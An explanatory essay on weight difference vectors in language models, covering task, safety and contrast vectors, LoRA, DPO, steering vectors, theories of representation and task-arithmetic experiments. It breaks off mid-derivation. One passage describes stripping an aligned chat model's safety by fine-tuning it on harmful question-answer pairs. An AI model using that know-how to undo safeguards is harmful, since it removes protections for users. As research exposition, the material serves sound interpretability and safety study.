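# When a difference between two models' weights represents a behavioural concept

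## Background: weights, fine-tuning and difference vectors

A difference vector is the weights of one model minus the weights of another, subtracted weight by weight, where both models have the same architecture and a common ancestor. Adding such a vector to a model often changes its behaviour in a fairly specific way. For example, the model may produce less toxic text or refuse dangerous requests more often. Researchers therefore name these vectors after behaviours, and there are now vectors for toxicity, harmfulness and safety. Calling something a safety vector suggests that it represents safety, but it may only be the direction in which one way of making one model safer happened to move that model's weights.

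For most of the history of deep learning, people regarded a network's weights as an unreadable by-product of training. *Model Merging* (2026) credits early experiments in adding difference vectors with challenging that view, because the resulting models behaved coherently, which "implied that weight space had structure, that directions in it were interpretable". The step from structure to interpretability is contested, and judging it requires understanding what the vectors are and how researchers make them.

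### Weights and training

A large language model performs a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on numbers that represent pieces of text, called tokens. Its weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and there may be billions or trillions of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains that nobody knows how to choose good values for them in advance. Developers start with random values and have the model predict the next word in a vast amount of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more probable. This first, very long stage is called pretraining.

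A model's weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight. Training changes the weights and so moves the point. For GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, weight space has about 175 billion dimensions.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and usually changes the weights much less than pretraining did. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write this as a change from the pretrained weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, uses prompts paired only with answers the model should give, and raises the probability of each token in an answer given the prompt and the tokens before it.

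Preference training also uses answers that it should not give. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, each prompt x comes with a preferred answer y_w and a dispreferred answer y_l. A frozen copy of the model, π_ref, serves as a reference, and training adjusts the model π to reduce

−log σ( β [ log π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] ),

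where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference. In words, the preferred answer should gain probability relative to the dispreferred one, compared with where both stood at the start. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round count for more. Notice that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so a training run can reduce it by pushing the bad answer down as well as by pushing the good one up. Supervised fine-tuning on the same good answers has no such option, and there is no reason to expect the two methods to displace the weights identically.

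Much of the work on difference vectors uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters and can use either loss. Hu and colleagues freeze each chosen d × k weight matrix W₀ and train only a product of two matrices, BA, which is added to it. B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 4, a full update would contain about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 32,768. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, one can compute W₀ + BA once and store the result as ordinary weights. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The method is still widely used, and *Adapters as Data* (2026) studies entire collections of these small additions, called adapters.

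An adapter is therefore already a difference vector, with no subtraction required. But one has to work with the product BA rather than its factors, because changes to the factors, such as flipping the signs of both B and A, can leave BA unchanged.

### Why two models can be subtracted at all

Subtracting one network's weights from another's makes sense only if weights in the same position do the same job in both networks. This is not true in general, because the units inside a layer have no natural order. Take a toy network with two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by one weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by a second weight. The network then adds the two results. If the first unit has weights 1 and 2 and the second has weights 3 and 4, the output for a positive input x is 2x + 12x = 14x. Swapping the units changes the list of weights from (1, 2, 3, 4)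 to (3, 4, 1, 2), but the output is still 14x. Subtracting the first list from the second gives (2, 2, −2, −2), a sizeable difference vector, even though the two networks behave identically. Averaging the two lists gives (2, 3, 2, 3), a network that outputs 12x instead of 14x.

A layer with n units has n! orderings of this kind, and a network with L such layers has (n!)^L (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*). Two networks that start from different random weights will settle on unrelated orderings. Fine-tuning from a shared starting point avoids this problem because the pretrained weights have already given each unit its role, and the comparatively small changes of fine-tuning tend to leave those roles in place. The definition of a difference vector therefore requires a common ancestor as well as a common architecture. Shared ancestry makes the subtraction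 meaningful because it compares corresponding units, but it does not ensure that the resulting vector has any particular meaning.

### The task vector, worked by hand

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the basic object its name. A task vector is the difference between a model after fine-tuning on a task and the same model before it:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_start.

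Adding a multiple of the vector τ to a model's weights θ gives an edited model with weights θ + λτ, where λ is the scaling coefficient. The vector can come from a different model with the same architecture, although Ilharco and colleagues combined only models derived from the same pretrained model in their experiments.

Suppose that a model has three weights.

| Model or vector | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
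|---|---|---|---|
| θ_start | 0.50 | −1.20 | 2.00 |
| θ_tuned | 0.70 | −1.20 | 1.60 |
| τ | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| θ_start + 0.5τ | 0.60 | −1.20 | 1.80 |
| θ_start − τ | 0.30 | −1.20 | 2.40 |

Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and λ = 0.5 gives the point midway between the starting model and the fine-tuned one. Setting λ = −1 negates the vector and gives the mirror image of the fine-tuned model across the starting model, a point that no training run has reached. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a model there will behave in the opposite way, or even produce sensible text. Experiments show that negation often works anyway, which is a large part of why people suspect that these vectors represent something.

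Ilharco and colleagues define a task as a dataset together with a loss function, so a particular set of comments with a particular loss is a task, but "toxicity" is not. They choose λ, which sets how much of the vector to add, by trying values on held-out data. An edit's success therefore depends partly on the vector and partly on this search.

### Three ways to build a difference vector

The constructions in use differ in which two models enter the subtraction, and so in what the subtraction holds fixed.

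A plain task vector, τ, is the difference between a model's starting weights and its fine-tuned weights. The two models share only their architecture and those starting weights, so τ contains everything that fine-tuning changed. Ilharco and colleagues made one by training GPT-2, a small early language model, on public online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8, then subtracted it to make the model less toxic. But a model that learns to produce such comments presumably also learns their length, topics and punctuation, so τ would include these as well as the abuse.

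A safety vector is the difference in weights from a less safe version of a model to a safer one. To get one, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model that had already been through alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 100 harmful questions paired with compliant answers, then subtracted the resulting weights from the original ones. They argue that this fine-tuning removes safety while preserving helpfulness and general ability, so the difference mainly reflects safety. They chose not to use a model from before alignment training as the less safe version because the usual alignment methods train helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference would contain both.

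The procedure does not enforce that premise, so how much is held fixed depends on whether the premise is true. If the unsafe model is a fine-tune of the safe one, then safe minus unsafe is the negative of an ordinary task vector. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes the method this way, as fine-tuning on harmful data and then negating the resulting adapter. The "safety" vector is therefore the reverse of whatever the model learned from a hundred harmful answers. It may still be a good stand-in for safety, but that needs to be tested by experiment.

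A contrast vector is the difference in weights between two fine-tunes of one model, trained towards opposite behaviours. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same harmful prompts. They trained one copy to begin its reply with a stock refusal and the other to begin with a stock phrase of compliance. They computed the loss only on those phrases and updated the same preselected weights in both runs, under 5 per cent of the total. They then subtracted the compliance copy's weights from the refusal copy's (θ⁺ − θ⁻) and added a multiple of the resulting vector to the original model.

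The contrast vector is one task vector minus another, θ⁺ − θ⁻ = (θ⁺ − θ_start) − (θ⁻ − θ_start), so any shift that the two runs share cancels. If θ⁺ is the fine-tune in the table and an opposed run ends at θ⁻ = (0.70, −1.10, 2.30), the contrast vector is (0.00, −0.10, −0.70). Both runs raised the first weight by 0.20, perhaps because they used the same prompts and format, and that change cancels. Of the three constructions, this one holds the most fixed, since prompts, loss and trainable weights can all match. The vector still reflects everything that differed between the runs, which includes the intended behaviour and also, for example, any difference in length or wording between the refusals and the compliant phrases. Adding it to θ_start with λ = 1 gives (0.50, −1.30, 1.30), which matches neither fine-tune and is another point that no training run has visited.

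A similar method subtracts the weights from a neutral training run instead of an opposite one. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, trained one adapter on about 18,000 synthetic documents exemplifying the written principles that Anthropic gives its Claude models. They trained a second adapter, from the same initialisation, on a similar number of documents based on a handbook of careful work with no ethical content. On its own, the second adapter made models easier to persuade to give harmful answers. This suggests that a plain task vector for the first adapter would have mixed the effect of the principles with an effect of training on synthetic documents, whatever their content.

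### Activations, probes and steering vectors

All of these vectors are in weight space. A separate, larger body of research looks for concepts in activations, the outputs that a model's internal components produce while it processes an input. Unlike weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, activations change with every token. At each layer, or successive stage of the computation, a token's activations form a vector much smaller than the full list of weights. In the largest GPT-3 model, that vector has 12,288 numbers, while the model has 175 billion weights.

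A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from these vectors. A researcher records activations for inputs with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits a weighted sum of the activation's entries that separates the two groups. The coefficients of the sum define a direction in activation space. If the probe does well on new inputs, the property can be read from the activations at that layer, though the model may not use it.

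Steering vectors serve to change behaviour. The commonest recipe is a difference of means, which Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write as

d = (1/|D_c|) Σ a(x) − (1/|D_c′|) Σ a(x),

where the first sum runs over the prompts in a set D_c that exhibits the concept, the second over a contrasting set D_c′, and a(x) is the activation at a chosen layer on the last token of prompt x. At run time one replaces the hidden state v with v + m·d, for some strength m. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a concrete case. For the trait "pirate", the researchers generated 100 pairs of prompts, appended an instruction to respond in pirate speak to one member of each pair, and took the mean difference in activations.

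A steering vector and a contrast vector are both differences between two opposed conditions. A steering vector compares two sets of prompts run through one unchanged model, and it affects the model only while it is being added. A contrast vector compares two models that have each been trained, and adding it produces a new set of weights that needs no further intervention.

"Task vector" also has a second meaning, which refers to activations. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use "task vector" for the hidden state at the final arrow of a prompt such as "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →". Inserting it at the arrow in a new prompt, "big →", can lead the model to supply an opposite without any examples.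 Other papers call similar objects function vectors or in-context vectors. Findings about these hidden states do not carry over to τ, because they don't involve a change in weights. From here on, "task vector" refers only to τ.

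## What it means to say that a vector represents a concept

In a hypothetical example, three teams each subtract a different vector from the weights of the same chat model. Each edit cuts the share of toxic replies to a fixed set of prompts from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, and each team reports that it has found a toxicity vector. The first team's model still answers the prompts but leaves out the abuse. The second team's model declines almost everything, including requests for recipes. The third team's model produces strings of broken words, which the toxicity-scoring software rates as harmless.

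That name can stand for three claims. The control claim is that adding or subtracting the vector changes how much toxic text the model produces. This is true of all three edits. The specificity claim is that the vector changes that behaviour and little else, which is false of the refusal and gibberish edits. The concept claim is that the vector corresponds to something the model itself uses as a concept of toxicity. Nothing so far establishes this, even for the content edit, which might lower the probability of a few hundred insults individually or make every reply sound more like a business letter.

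Papers often don't specify which claim they are making. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that machine learning researchers are vague about what it means to represent a human concept, and so provide anecdotal evidence instead of testable hypotheses. By contrast, *From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) defines a concept in practice by a set of examples that share a meaning or characteristic. This definition is workable, but the set also picks out anything else its examples have in common, as does the data used to make a task vector.

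### Six tests

Each claim implies that certain experiments should come out a certain way.

| Test | What the researcher does | Claim it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Adds the vector to a model that rarely shows the behaviour, and looks for the behaviour | Control |
| Reversal | Subtracts the vector, and looks for less of the behaviour | Control |
| Specificity | Measures fluency, knowledge and replies to unrelated prompts before and after the edit | Specificity |
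| Transfer | Repeats the edit on new kinds of prompt, and on other models with the same ancestor | Control over a wider range; concept, weakly |
| Agreement | Builds several vectors for one behaviour from different data and losses, and compares them | Concept |
| Match with internal states | Checks whether the edit changes the activations that carry the concept, or the model's use of them | Concept |

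The sufficiency test can be trivial for a plain task vector, because adding all of τ to the starting model just reproduces the fine-tuned model. The test is informative only when no training run has already produced the resulting model, for example when a contrast vector is used or the vector is added to a different model.

For a task vector, reversal meets that condition, but all three hypothetical edits are successful reversals. The refusal vector could pass both tests, because subtracting it makes the model refuse more, so adding it may well make the model refuse less, and a model that refuses less will write more abuse on request. The gibberish vector would probably fail the sufficiency test. If subtracting a vector wrecks the model's language, there is no reason to expect that adding it would produce insults.

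The result of a specificity test depends on what the researcher measures. Harmless prompts reveal the problem with the refusal edit, and a measure of fluency reveals the problem with the gibberish edit, but other failures are easier to miss. In a small Google model, Su and colleagues identified five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that they associated with San Francisco. They reversed the sign of those heads' output, which is equivalent to multiplying certain weights by −1. When they asked for five cities in California, the model left out San Francisco but listed New York City, London and Chicago. Its English was still fluent, so a researcher who checked only for fluency and the missing city would have called the edit specific.

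A specificity test also needs a random vector of the same size as a control. If the random vector also cuts toxicity to 2 per cent, the original result may show only that a change of that size damages the model.

Transfer to new prompts matters because an edit may fix only the cases that resemble its training data. If the content edit removes insults from forum comments but not from film scripts, it controls a narrower behaviour than its name suggests. Transfer to another model is harder to interpret. The edit may work there only because of what both models inherited from their common ancestor. If it fails, the second model may handle toxicity differently, so the failure is weak evidence about the first model.

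Agreement between vectors obtained in different ways helps to separate a concept from its confounds, the other things that differed between the training runs. If one team uses forum comments and supervised fine-tuning, and another uses film dialogue and DPO, whatever their vectors share is unlikely to come from the typical length of a forum comment or a quirk of one loss. Cosine similarity measures this overlap, and is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The overlap between vectors that the same two methods produce for unrelated behaviours is a fairer baseline than the overlap between random directions. In GPT-3's weight space, random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about two millionths, so almost any overlap looks large by comparison.

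Two edits with no altered weights in common could still affect the same concept. For example, they could change different layers but both weaken the same internal signal of toxicity. Conversely, two models can behave alike for different internal reasons, so some researchers study mechanistic similarity separately from behavioural similarity. To find out what an edit does to a concept, we have to look at the model's internal states, and that requires an account of what makes an internal state about toxicity.

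### When an internal state represents something

In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal state of a network. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) cites the philosopher William Ramsey's warning that, under this usage, nearly every causal step between input and output counts as a representation. The gibberish vector would also count, because it has a causal effect on toxicity.

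Correlation with a concept is also not enough for a vector to represent it. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that a statistical link between a state and a stimulus gives no basis for calling the state mistaken, and does not settle what the state is about. For example, an activation that rises with toxicity may rise equally with swearing, so the correlation alone does not show which of the two it represents.

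Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to make the notion of representation testable in language models. Harding studies patterns of activations, where a pattern is the set of activation vectors a model produces across all the inputs in a task. Harding gives three criteria for saying that a pattern represents a property Z of the inputs: the pattern carries information about Z, the model uses that information for the task, and an activation can misrepresent Z.

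Information here means mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before one sees the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe that predicts Z well on inputs outside its training set is evidence that the quantity is large.

To test whether a model uses information about Z, one edits an activation to remove some of that information while leaving its information about other properties nearly unchanged. If the model uses the information, its performance should get worse in a way that the loss explains. Harding discusses a model that, when continuing "the man with the children", gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the edit removes information about whether the subject is singular, these probabilities should move towards 50–50. A change to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were"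 might also lower the model's score, but it would not show that the model had been using information about whether the subject is singular. The gibberish edit fails for the same reason, since the output becomes less toxic only because it is gibberish.

The requirement to keep other information the same is hard to meet. Iterative null space projection repeatedly removes from activations whatever a linear probe could use to read a property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) relays Harding's argument that this method cannot distinguish the content researchers have in mind from confounding content. Subtracting a plain task vector has the same weakness.

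Misrepresentation matters because representations should explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose BERT, an early Google language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The proposed explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Harding's test is to shift the relevant activation towards "noun" and change nothing else. If BERT becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the activation had misrepresented the word.

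Yetman proposes a similar list without the misrepresentation criterion. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The system has to exploit the information in a way that is relevant to its content. Someone who mops up milk with a map of Toronto is using the map, but not the information it carries about the city. Yetman requires robust behaviour rather than successful behaviour because the map still represents the city even if a person consistently reads it upside down and reliably gets lost.

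### Weights as dispositions

Weights fail the information criterion as it stands because, as *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023) notes, only activations correspond to a given input. Let Z be whether a prompt is toxic, and suppose half of the prompts are, so H(Z) is 1 bit. An activation that reveals the answer perfectly leaves no uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit of information about Z. A weight has the same value for every prompt, so knowing it leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit and gives no information about Z. Harding makes the same point about a single activation vector, which taken by itself is a constant and so carries only trivial information.

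One could vary the model instead of the prompt. Across a large collection of models, some fine-tuned on abuse and some not, the weights would carry information about which models had been fine-tuned on it. But only a researcher who has the collection can use that information. A single model processing a prompt has no access to the weights it might have had, so it cannot exploit the information in Yetman's sense.

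Misrepresentation raises a similar difficulty. An activation can misrepresent one comment and correctly represent the next. A difference vector is the same for both comments, so it cannot misrepresent either, although adding it to a model's weights may make activations misrepresent comments more often.

A theory of content based on function may still count confounds as part of what a difference vector represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses theories on which content depends partly on what the system is set up to do with a state. Training shaped the difference vector to lower the loss on a particular dataset. If that function fixes the content, then a vector from training on forum comments is about the statistical character of those comments, including the confounds.

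It is therefore better to treat weight vectors and activations as different kinds of things. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, recommends distinguishing the contents stored in a network's weights from the contents of its activation vectors. The stored contents can naturally be understood as dispositions, or standing tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. Sugar, for example, is soluble even when it is dry. Likewise, a model's weights determine how it would respond to any prompt, while an activation is a state that occurs during its response to one prompt. On this view, a difference vector describes a change in the model's dispositions.

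A disposition may still be conceptual if it is organised around a concept. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out and criticises an example of what this could mean from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A tiny language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. One speaker might understand them through 100 separate dispositions, and another through 20 underlying states, one for each word. Both understand every sentence, but they should differ in how they learn and forget. The speaker with 20 states can understand a new sentence after meeting its two words elsewhere, and losing one state would affect all ten sentences that contain its word.

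The same reasoning gives a test for the content edit. Suppose abusive replies come in ten kinds of insult and ten settings. A team builds its vector from 50 of the 100 combinations, chosen so that every kind and every setting appears. If the vector acts on something all the cases share, abuse should also decrease in the other 50, whereas an edit that suppressed separate responses would have little effect there. The team can then fine-tune the edited model to be abusive again in a few combinations and see whether abuse returns in the rest.

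Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, makes a related argument using the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires an internal structure that is the common cause of a whole family of responses. Behaving as if one followed the rule is not enough, but the rule need not be explicitly stored. Changing the structure should change all of the responses, whereas an intervention on a model that had memorised each answer separately would have only a local effect. As preliminary evidence, Budding cites an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model's output also put the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

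This reply supports a claim about weights, but a weaker one than the name "toxicity vector" suggests. Wright objects to Evans that evidence for a shared state is no reason to describe that state in terms of meaning, since one could just as well say that a single physical state is involved in all the cases. Similarly, a common cause behind all abusive replies might be better labelled "hostility" or "informality" than "toxicity". Budding allows that such common causes need not have a semantic description at all, and that a speaker may have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule without the concepts needed to state it.

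Evans also gave a reason to want more than a shared state. A rat that avoids a food which once made it sick has only a disposition to avoid it. A person who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it too, but can also keep it away from their family or take a little each day to build up immunity. By analogy, a concept of toxicity should play a role in several tasks, such as writing abuse, recognising it in other people's comments and toning down a draft. If the content edit affects only the writing of abuse, it would pass a typical specificity test but resemble the rat's aversion. If it also weakens the model's ability to moderate comments, the case for a concept is stronger, even though the same test would record the loss as an unwanted side effect.

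### The linear representation hypothesis and the step to weights

If activations can represent toxicity and weights cannot in the same sense, then a weight edit most obviously involves the concept through its effect on activations. Much work on activations assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features of their inputs as directions in activation space. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where adding a fixed male-to-female vector to the vector for "king" gives approximately the vector for "queen".

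*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of the hypothesis. The strong version is that every feature is a direction, but there are counterexamples. Some language models, for example, place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is that only some features are directions. No counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the feature wasn't one of those.

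Lee and colleagues therefore propose a separate claim for each combination of model, layer, feature and set of inputs D. The feature is linearly represented if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

E over x in D of ℓ( W·a(x) + b, y(x) ) ≤ ε,

where a(x) is the activation at that layer for input x, y(x) is the correct value of the feature, ℓ measures the error and ε is the error one is willing to tolerate. In words, a linear probe can read the feature accurately enough, on average. This shows only that the representation has formed. Whether the model uses it is a separate question, and answering it requires an intervention on the activation that changes the output in the corresponding way. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) also warns that being able to separate classes with a linear probe does not guarantee a consistent direction that one could use to manipulate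 the concept.

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which feature it is trained to detect. In one experiment in the survey, researchers fitted linear probes to a small model trained on records of Othello games. Probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were right only 62–75 per cent of the time, while those trained to tell "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers. Toxicity could easily be similar, with a slightly different feature being easier to read from the model than the obvious one.

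The hypothesis concerns activations, and on its own it implies nothing about difference vectors. It does show how a constant can be related to a concept, though. A steering vector is also a constant, and it carries no more information about the prompt than a weight does. Its connection with a concept comes from the fact that the model's own activations vary along the same direction. Bigelow and colleagues model this with the odds that a concept c, such as a persona, applies given a prompt x, compared with its absence c′:

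log [ p(c|x) / p(c′|x) ] = log [ p(c) / p(c′) ] + log [ p(x|c) / p(x|c′) ].

The last term is the evidence in the prompt, and the term before it is the model's prior inclination towards the concept. Steering shifts this inclination by an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt. In tests with five personas, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the language model's probabilities. A weight edit might work similarly, by permanently changing how readily the model adopts an abusive manner.

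Extending the hypothesis to weights requires a further assumption that, on prompts where toxicity matters, adding the difference vector changes behaviour mainly by moving activations along the direction that represents toxicity, or by changing what later layers do with that direction. The existence of the direction does not guarantee this. The refusal edit could move activations along a direction for refusal without moving them along the toxicity direction, and the gibberish edit would presumably disturb many directions at once. Steering also adds the same vector to the activation whatever the prompt, whereas adding λΔW to a weight matrix adds λΔW·a(x) to that matrix's output, which depends on the prompt. An edit also doesn't have to work through a single direction to be conceptual. For example, an edit could change how a model handles the days of the week on their circle.

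The content edit can satisfy the premise in two ways. If it changes the activations themselves, a toxicity probe fitted to the original model should give lower readings when the edited model writes its replies. If it changes only what later layers do with those activations, the readings will stay the same while the output changes, and a researcher who relied on the probe would wrongly conclude that the edit had nothing to do with the concept. Researchers can detect this second case by pushing the activations along the toxicity direction in both models and comparing how much the output changes.

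## What adding and subtracting weight differences achieves

Most of the evidence on difference vectors comes from tests of control and specificity modelled on those of Ilharco and colleagues, who subtracted task vectors to remove behaviours, added them to combine abilities, and arranged them into analogies. The results are strong enough to need an explanation. The best one available is that a task vector is something much more limited than a concept, namely a summary of how to lower one loss on one dataset.

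### Subtracting a vector

To make their toxicity vector, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments for five full passes through the data. They generated 1,000 continuations of the phrase "I don't care if this is controversial", which encourages toxic text, with each edited model. They used a classifier to count the toxic continuations. To check fluency, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, so lower is better.

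| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic continuations (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |

Gradient ascent runs fine-tuning in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the toxic comments less probable. It eliminated toxic continuations, but a perplexity above ten billion means that the model could no longer produce language, as in the gibberish edit. The random vector changed nothing, so the size of the edit alone does not explain the toxicity vector's effect. Subtracting the toxicity vector also did better on both measures than fine-tuning on harmless comments, the obvious alternative.

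The researchers tried eleven values of λ from 0 to 1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original model's, so the edited model's perplexity could not have been much higher. The experiment therefore shows that some edit within that limit cut toxicity sixfold, but not that subtracting the vector preserves fluency at every value of λ.

The effect is also weaker in smaller models. Subtraction cut toxic continuations from 4.3 to 1.8 per cent in GPT-2 Medium, but only from 3.7 to 2.5 per cent in GPT-2 Small. The random vector gave 3.2 per cent in the small model. Each figure is based on 1,000 continuations, so the small model's results are 37, 25 and 32 toxic texts, and differences of that size could easily be chance.

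Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a narrow test of specificity, and an evasive or bland model could probably pass it. Continuations of a single phrase are also a weak test of transfer. Ilharco and colleagues partly addressed this by testing on a public collection of varied prompts with a different toxicity classifier. The trend was similar, although a lot of toxicity remained on the 1,200 hardest prompts.

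Their other subtraction experiments used CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies images by matching them to written labels. They fine-tuned it separately on eight datasets, including handwritten digits, traffic signs, cars and satellite photographs, and subtracted each task vector in turn. The target score below is the average accuracy on the dataset whose task vector was subtracted. The control score is accuracy on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. ViT-L/14 is the largest of the three versions of CLIP.

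| Target / control accuracy (%) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.3 / 63.4 | 55.2 / 68.3 | 64.8 / 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 90.2 / 48.2 | 92.5 / 58.3 | 94.0 / 72.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 24.0 / 60.9 | 21.3 / 65.4 | 19.0 / 72.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 45.7 / 61.5 | 53.1 / 66.0 | 60.9 / 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7 / 0.3 | 1.9 / 0.7 | 3.9 / 16.3 |

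The researchers again limited the loss of control accuracy by choosing the highest λ that preserved at least 95 per cent of it. The comparison with the random vector is still informative because, in the largest model, both edits reduced control accuracy to 72.9 per cent, but the task vector reduced accuracy on the target tasks by 45.8 points and the random vector by only 3.9.

Results for individual datasets suggest that subtraction changes what a model does with information without removing it, although Ilharco and colleagues call the effect forgetting. On handwritten digits, subtraction reduced the largest model's accuracy from 76.4 to 2.7 per cent. A model that could no longer tell the ten digits apart would score about 10 per cent by guessing. To score so far below chance, the edited model must still distinguish many of the digits, because its output has to depend on the right answer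 to avoid it.

Subtraction worked much less well on scenes, where accuracy fell only from 68.3 to 50.8 per cent. Generally, the more fine-tuning had improved accuracy on a task, the more subtraction reduced it. Ilharco and colleagues note that the method is therefore weakest when a model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly, because fine-tuning then adds little. For such cases, they suggest moving only part of the way from the original model towards the one produced by gradient ascent. In their tests on CLIP, this gave a better trade-off between target and control accuracy than subtraction.

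Later methods have lowered target accuracy further on the same benchmark. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a target accuracy of 3.6 per cent for the largest CLIP model, with control accuracy at 73.2 per cent. The method combines a different way of fine-tuning with a separate scaling coefficient for each block of weights. The eight datasets were the same, so quite different vectors can remove the same ability, and one vector's success does not make it the only direction for that task.

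### Adding vectors and forming analogies

When Ilharco and colleagues added two CLIP task vectors to the original model, the combined model kept on average 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the two specialised models. The best model built from all eight vectors kept 91.2 per cent, compared with 99.4 per cent for a model trained on all eight datasets together. Pairs of vectors from T5, a Google language model, kept 96.7 per cent, even though the researchers had downloaded the fine-tuned versions from a public website.

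"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" suggests that the vectors combine so well because they are nearly at right angles to each other. Random directions are too, so this is weak evidence that each vector has its own meaning. The exceptions are more informative. Similarity was highest among the vectors for handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which all require reading digits, and between the vectors for two collections of satellite images. Adding the vector for handwritten digits can even improve accuracy on house numbers. This is a modest success on the transfer and agreement tests, and suggests that the vectors contain something about digits in general as well as the look of one dataset.

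The analogies test whether parts of a vector can be exchanged. Suppose a team has product reviews from Amazon labelled as positive or negative, but only unlabelled reviews from Yelp. Ilharco and colleagues estimate the missing vector as

τ(Yelp, sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon, sentiment) + [ τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text) ],

where the two "text" vectors come from training on the reviews without labels. On Yelp reviews, the smallest T5 model scored 88.6 per cent after fine-tuning on Amazon labels, 89.9 per cent with the analogy and 91.1 per cent after fine-tuning on Yelp labels. For the largest model the figures were 95.0, 95.1 and 95.5 per cent. The gains are small, but they suggest that the Amazon sentiment vector contained something specific to Amazon, which the bracket partly replaced. A name such as "sentiment vector" would hide that component.

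One of their analogies added a new category to CLIP. They collected 50 pictures each of kings, queens, men and women, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each category to label its pictures "something", a name they chose so that the original model would score close to zero. They then built a vector for kings without using any pictures of kings, as τ(queen) + τ(man) − τ(woman). Adding this vector to the largest model raised its accuracy on kings from 0 to 100 per cent and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by one percentage point.

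There is a simpler possible explanation for this than a weight-space version of the famous result with word vectors. All three vectors come from training the model to call a picture of a person "something", and one net copy of that tendency remains in the sum. The reported scores cover the target category and ImageNet but not the other three categories, so an edit that made the model call every portrait "something" would score just as well.

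### Why the arithmetic works

A simple argument from calculus explains much of this. The gradient of a loss L at weights θ, written ∇L(θ), lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent, the basic form of training, moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction. If fine-tuning consists of a single step, the new weights are θ_start − η∇L(θ_start), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Subtracting the starting weights gives

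τ = −η∇L(θ_start).

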